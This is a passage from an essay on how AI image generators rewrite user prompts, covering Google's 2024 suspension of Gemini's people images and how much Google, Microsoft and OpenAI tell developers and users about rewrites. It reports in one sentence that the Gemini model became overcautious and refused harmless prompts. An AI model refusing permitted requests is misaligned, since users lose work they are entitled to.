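At the start of that month, Google added image generation to its Gemini app, using its Imagen 2 model. Within about three weeks, it had suspended the app's ability to generate pictures of people. In *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, Morris (2024) reported that critics, including Elon Musk, had objected that the images misrepresented the race of historical figures.

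A day later, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators. He wrote that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may not want people of only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as prompts for "a white veterinarian with a dog" or for people in particular historical settings. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

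Google's aim was reasonable for the football players, because that prompt leaves ethnicity open. Google's mistake was applying the new default to prompts that stated or implied an ethnicity. Raghavan did not explain whether the tuning rewrote prompts, changed the model's weights or both, so we can't tell whether rewriting caused the mistake.

Checking the prompt, as *EquiSteer* does for gender, can prevent part of this problem. Detecting what a prompt only implies is harder. For example, "a soldier in 1820" doesn't mention ethnicity or gender, and what it implies about them depends on the army.

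### Who decides, and whether the user is told

The provider makes most of these decisions. It trains the image model, writes the rewriter's instructions and chooses the default settings. The deployer, a company that builds an app on the provider's model, has less control, and how much depends on the provider. Google lets developers turn off the Imagen rewriter, while Microsoft did not let its customers turn off or customise the rewriting for DALL-E 3. Developers using OpenAI's models can send a prompt through a chat model, which revises it, or directly to the image model.

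GPT-Image-2.6 plans the picture itself even when developers call it directly, and it uses the highest of three planning settings unless they choose another. OpenAI says the model doesn't support the setting that requests a summary of its reasoning, so developers can adjust the amount of planning but apparently can't read the plan.

Developers can see many of the rewritten prompts. OpenAI returns the revised prompt along with the picture, and Microsoft did the same. Google returns it only if the original had fewer than 30 words, so developers can't check what Google's rewriter changed in longer prompts, where users have specified the most.

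In their guides to rewriting, none of the three companies asks developers to show users the new prompt. Developers therefore decide whether someone who typed "a bowl of noodles" learns that a rewriter added chopsticks. Google's own Media Studio handles this better, because a user who clicks "Help me write" sees the enhanced prompt in a box and can edit it before generating anything.

Showing users the rewritten prompt reveals only the additions made in words. If the rewritten prompt doesn't mention the colour of the roses and the image network makes them red, users can't tell from the text that the model chose the colour.
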